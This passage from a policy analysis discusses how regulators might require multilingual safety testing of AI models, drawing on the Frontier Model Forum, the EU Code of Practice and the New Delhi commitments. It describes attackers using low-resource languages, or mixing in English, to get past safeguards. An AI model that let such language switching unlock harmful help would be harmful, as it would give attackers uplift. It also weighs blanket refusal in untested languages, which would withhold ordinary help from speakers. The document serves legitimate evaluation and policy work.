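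The Forum recommends a lower threshold for including a language in jailbreak and other adversarial tests, because attackers can exploit any language, even one that few people ordinarily use with the model. The number of speakers helps estimate how many ordinary users a failure will affect, but a regulator can learn almost nothing from it about what a determined attacker will try. By this reasoning, an adversarial test should include Yoruba even if it makes up only 1% of the traffic.

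It is also the expensive part, because the Forum wants native speakers to carry out the attacks, and people who combine fluency with expertise in, say, biology to design and grade the tests. It also recommends testing combinations of language, cultural context and the attacker's fluency or expertise. Twenty languages, three cultural contexts and three levels of fluency already make 180 combinations.

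The Forum warns developers against relying only on a single aggregate score, machine-translated English benchmarks or unvalidated LLM judges. It recommends reporting results by language, by dialect or script where relevant, by category of harm and by how testers elicited the response, along with how often graders disagreed. Developers should validate an LLM judge separately for each language and cultural context. They should also test the model and the finished product separately to tell whether the model or a filter has failed.

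Even a separate score for each language may be too coarse for these risks, because the same response could need different risk assessments in two countries that share a language. The Forum wants tests to measure uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. A response about biological materials may be low-risk in a country that restricts access to them and dangerous in one that doesn't.

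It is unclear how much of this the public would see. The Forum proposes that developers in future disclose their methods and "aggregate results" but keep sensitive test items private. "Aggregate results" could mean a total for each language or one total for everything. The brief also describes emerging practice and doesn't commit the Forum's members to following it.

### Only the languages and uses that the developer declares

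*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that developers should concentrate their tests on the languages they claim to support, because data and measuring tools are scarce outside English. It responds to a draft of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook that helps developers of general-purpose models comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the submission, the draft would have expected developers of multilingual models to run evaluations in all major European languages.

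A developer that promises good service in English and Spanish, and tests both, has made a promise it can keep. Makers of self-driving cars also restrict their safety claims to the conditions they have tested. But a self-driving car can stay out of untested places, while a chatbot will usually answer a message in Yoruba whether or not its developer claims to support the language. If the developer in the example declares only English and Spanish, it meets the requirement even though the model still gives 80 unsafe responses in Swahili and Yoruba per 10,000 harmful requests.

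This form also gives developers a reason to declare as little as possible. A regulator could counter this by treating a language as declared if the developer advertises in it, sells to customers who use it or gets more than a set share of its traffic from it. Attackers could still use an undeclared language.

European law already relies on intended use. The AI Act's documentation rules for high-risk systems, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex 4*, require developers to report the system's accuracy for the "specific persons or groups of persons" on whom it is meant to be used. This is workable for software that screens job applications. For general-purpose models, *Annex XI* (2024) requires developers to describe the tasks the model is intended to perform. When those tasks include almost anything a person might write, the description does little to narrow down the groups to test.

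### A duty to keep searching

Averages, floors, gap limits, tiers and declarations protect only the groups that someone has identified. To cover the rest, a regulator can require developers to keep searching for groups in which the model fails and to fix the failures they find.

Compliance with such a duty depends on the developer's actions rather than the invented model's scores. The developer complies if it finds the Yoruba problem, reports it and fixes it on time, and breaks the rule if it knows about the problem and does nothing. If it never tested Yoruba, whether it complied depends on how much searching the rule requires.

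A duty to search for failing groups is weakest when a developer reports finding none. The developer may have an excellent model or may have searched badly, and it has a reason to search badly because every discovery creates work. The rule would have to set a minimum effort, such as a number of languages to test per year, tests by outsiders and a way for users to complain in their own language. It would also have to define a failing group, because anyone can assemble one afterwards from a model's errors. A reasonable definition would cover groups that an evaluator can describe in advance and in which the model fails again on new requests.

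The final *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) contains some of the parts. Its safety chapter is about systemic risks, so it wouldn't cover, for example, an incomplete answer in Spanish about postal voting. Developers that sign the Code agree to track serious incidents, record the "victim or affected group", analyse the causes and note related patterns, such as near misses. They also agree to update their report on a model when its use changes materially, which would arguably include a deal that moves Yoruba from 1% to 10% of the traffic. For their most capable models, they must update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

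Incident reports come only after someone has been harmed and somebody has noticed. For tests before release, the Code's standards include external validity, meaning that results should be a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Developers may show this by documenting how diverse the test is and how it differs from real use. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises a related provision, under which the methods used to draw out a model's capabilities must match the model's expected use context and the capabilities of likely misusers. An official could argue from either provision that testing only in English is not enough for a model that people use in 20 languages.

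The Code's commitments on incident reporting and publication don't mention languages. Its public summaries need only "high-level descriptions" of the risk assessment, so the EU's AI Office could see scores by language that the public does not. The Code is also optional. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, and the European Commission was to begin enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026.

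### The New Delhi commitments

Some developers have made a separate promise about languages. India's technology minister announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (IANS, 2026) describes them as a landmark outcome of the summit. Thirteen developers signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and India's Sarvam AI, according to *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026).

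Under one of two voluntary commitments, companies will publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their systems. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) gives the deadline as the next summit, to be held in Geneva in 2027. If the data are broken down by language, regulators could use them to set the weights in a published mix.

The other commitment is called "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations". According to the Indian ministry's account in the Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, organisations and governments will work together on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for testing in under-represented languages and cultural contexts. As described, the commitment covers the means of testing but not the results, so a company could meet it by paying for a Yoruba benchmark even if its model then scored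 60% on it.

Bhatia and colleagues read the commitment as somewhat stronger: a clear though nonbinding requirement that developers test their models in many languages. They welcome it as a first step but worry that it could become a box-checking exercise. They want independent researchers to be able to test models without legal threats, and companies to periodically publish the detailed results of their own tests. Without published results, outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept the promise. The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, but those reports may or may not include scores for separate languages.

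### Letting readers choose the weights

A regulator could also require developers to publish a score for every listed stratum and let each buyer calculate a weighted average for its own purposes. In the invented example, a health line in Lagos with 90% of its requests in Yoruba and 10% in English would get an average of 63.9%, while a coding company in Texas that works only in English would get 99%.

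*Who Defines "Best"?* shows how much the choice can matter. It analyses 135,634 votes on 53 models from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, where people compare two answers and pick the better one. About 30% of the prompts were about programming and AI. None of the eight Claude models ranked in the overall top 20, but three ranked in the top five for data processing and analysis. The model minimax-m1 ranked 19th overall and first in maths. The researchers built an interface where users select categories, read sample prompts, set the weights and see the models re-ranked.

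Only ten people tried the interface in the study, all with AI experience, so there is little evidence about how well others would use it. Changing the weights also can't correct flaws in the measure itself. When voters compared a right and a wrong answer to a maths problem, they picked the right one only 74% of the time.

As a regulation, this option would require publication but set no minimum standard. That suits buyers who know their own traffic and can choose another model. It does much less for a patient who has no say in which model the clinic uses, or for the victim of an attacker who got a model's help by asking in Yoruba.

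### Who should choose the groups

Developers know their traffic best but also have the most to gain from a convenient list of groups, so at the very least someone else should be able to add to it. The Frontier Model Forum considers government AI safety institutes natural partners for tests in local languages, because they can bring together native speakers with the right expertise and provide secure facilities for dangerous material. That seems right for tests about weapons and cyberattacks, but an institute is less likely to know what people in a particular district ask about their health.

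Bhatia and colleagues recommend involving local experts, speakers of the language and likely users from the beginning. They give the example of tuberculosis, which is common in India but much rarer in most Western countries, so a health test translated from English may leave out what Indian patients want to know about it. For the Samiksha tests, Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project worked with India's community health workers, who contributed the terms that people use and their preferences about the length of answers. In Singapore's red-teaming challenge, the Indian experts likewise added caste to the list of biases.

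Local people can't nominate every group either, and some groups have nobody to speak for them. Drawing languages at random would help. Suppose a regulator keeps a long list of languages and draws 59 of them after the developer has finished the model. If 5% or more of the languages on the list were below the floor, the chance of missing all of them would be at most

0.95⁵⁹ = 4.8%

Passing in all 59 languages therefore supports the claim that fewer than 5% of the listed languages are below the floor, as long as the test result in each language is correct. At 299 prompts per language, this takes 17,641 prompts, about half as many as covering Anthropic's 112 cells. The developer can't prepare only for the languages in the test, because it doesn't know which ones they will be.

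The claim is about the share of languages, and many languages have few speakers. If the regulator draws languages in proportion to their speakers, with repeats allowed, the same calculation applies to the share of people. Either way, the regulator needs competent graders in every language drawn, and can't conclude anything definite from the result about a language that wasn't drawn.

### Groups too small to measure

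An evaluator can write extra test prompts for a group with little traffic, but sometimes too few speakers are available to write them or grade the responses. Suppose an evaluator can get only 20 prompts in Igala, and the model handles 18 of them safely. The measured rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 68% to 99%. If the required minimum is 80%, that range falls on both sides of it, so whether the model passes depends on whether someone has to prove that it meets the minimum or that it doesn't.

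A rule that fails a model only when the data show it is below the floor would pass this one, and would give developers a reason to keep their tests small. Requiring the data to show that the model is above the floor would fail it and almost any other model, because a model would have to get all 20 right. A model with a true rate of 95% would do that only 36% of the time.

A third verdict, "not measured", is more accurate than either of these. It shouldn't count as a pass, and it should have consequences, such as a deadline for collecting more prompts or restrictions on what the model does in that language.

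Deciding how finely to divide the groups involves a similar trade-off. *Who Defines "Best"?* tried sorting the LMArena prompts into between 100 and 600 clusters and settled on 400 as a compromise. More clusters gave more specific topics but fewer votes in each, which made it harder to tell any two models apart. A regulator that splits Arabic into 26 dialects would face the same difficulty and might do better to start with a few very different dialects.

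### Whether to decline or warn in an untested language

Declining every request in an untested language would stop most of the unsafe responses in it, including the 40 from Yoruba in the four-language example. It would also remove every useful answer to a Yoruba speaker, and far more people ask for help with a letter or a symptom than ask how to hurt someone. Software would have to identify the language first, which is unreliable for short messages, related dialects and code-switching. Attackers could get around the block by mixing in some English.

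Warning users burdens them much less. A short notice that nobody has tested the model in Igala, and that medical or legal answers need checking, lets an honest user decide how far to trust the model. Speakers of the language should write the notice, because the model may write it badly. But people stop reading notices they see every day, and no warning will deter someone who wants a harmful answer.

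How a model responds in an untested language should depend on the subject. For most requests, a warning is probably enough. For weapons, serious cyberattacks and similar dangers, the model should be more restrictive than in a tested language, because attackers have the most to gain from switching languages on these subjects. One method is to translate the request into English and apply the English safeguards as an extra check. This will miss some requests when the translation is wrong, so it can't replace testing in the original language.

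The choice matters most when a rule covers only declared languages, because without a provision for other languages, a developer has no obligations under the rule to the people who use them.

### Whether floors would drive developers out of small languages

The most serious practical objection to floors is that a developer might respond by dropping the language. Testing the model in Yoruba and fixing its failures costs money, and Yoruba accounts for 1% of the traffic in the example. Blocking Yoruba would be cheaper and would satisfy the floor. Yoruba speakers would then lose even a flawed service because of a rule meant to protect them.

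*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* supports the first half of this argument. It describes a shortage of data and of tools for measuring risk outside English, and recommends that developers spend limited resources on the languages they claim to support. The second half is a prediction, since the paper doesn't say that any developer would withdraw. The prediction is plausible for a small language like Igala, but less so for Yoruba or Swahili, where a company would give up tens of millions of possible customers.

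Withdrawing support for a language is also hard. A model learns languages from its pretraining data without anyone deciding to support them, so the developer would have to build and maintain a block. Attackers can often get around a block, so the developer would still need safeguards in that language. Withdrawal would mainly save the developer the work of serving ordinary users well.

A regulator can design the rule to reduce the incentive. It can set a minimum safety standard for small languages without requiring the same accuracy as in English, give developers time to fix failures in a language before any penalty applies, and count blocking a language as a failure to serve it, so that blocking doesn't produce a perfect score. Companies could also share the costs, since a Yoruba test that one company or institute pays for can serve every developer. The submission asks for industry-wide coordination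 on multilingual tests, and the New Delhi signatories have promised to help develop datasets and benchmarks.

These replies work better for some floors than for others. If a model readily explains in Igala how to make a weapon, withdrawing that help is the right result and harms nobody in the community. A high floor for the accuracy of everyday answers could do harm if the developer meets it by no longer offering the model in a language. Someone with no doctor nearby may be better off with a chatbot that is right 70% of the time and is labelled as such than with no chatbot, at least if its errors are mostly harmless. For accuracy in small languages, a published score, a warning and a duty to improve are therefore safer than a floor that can be met this way.
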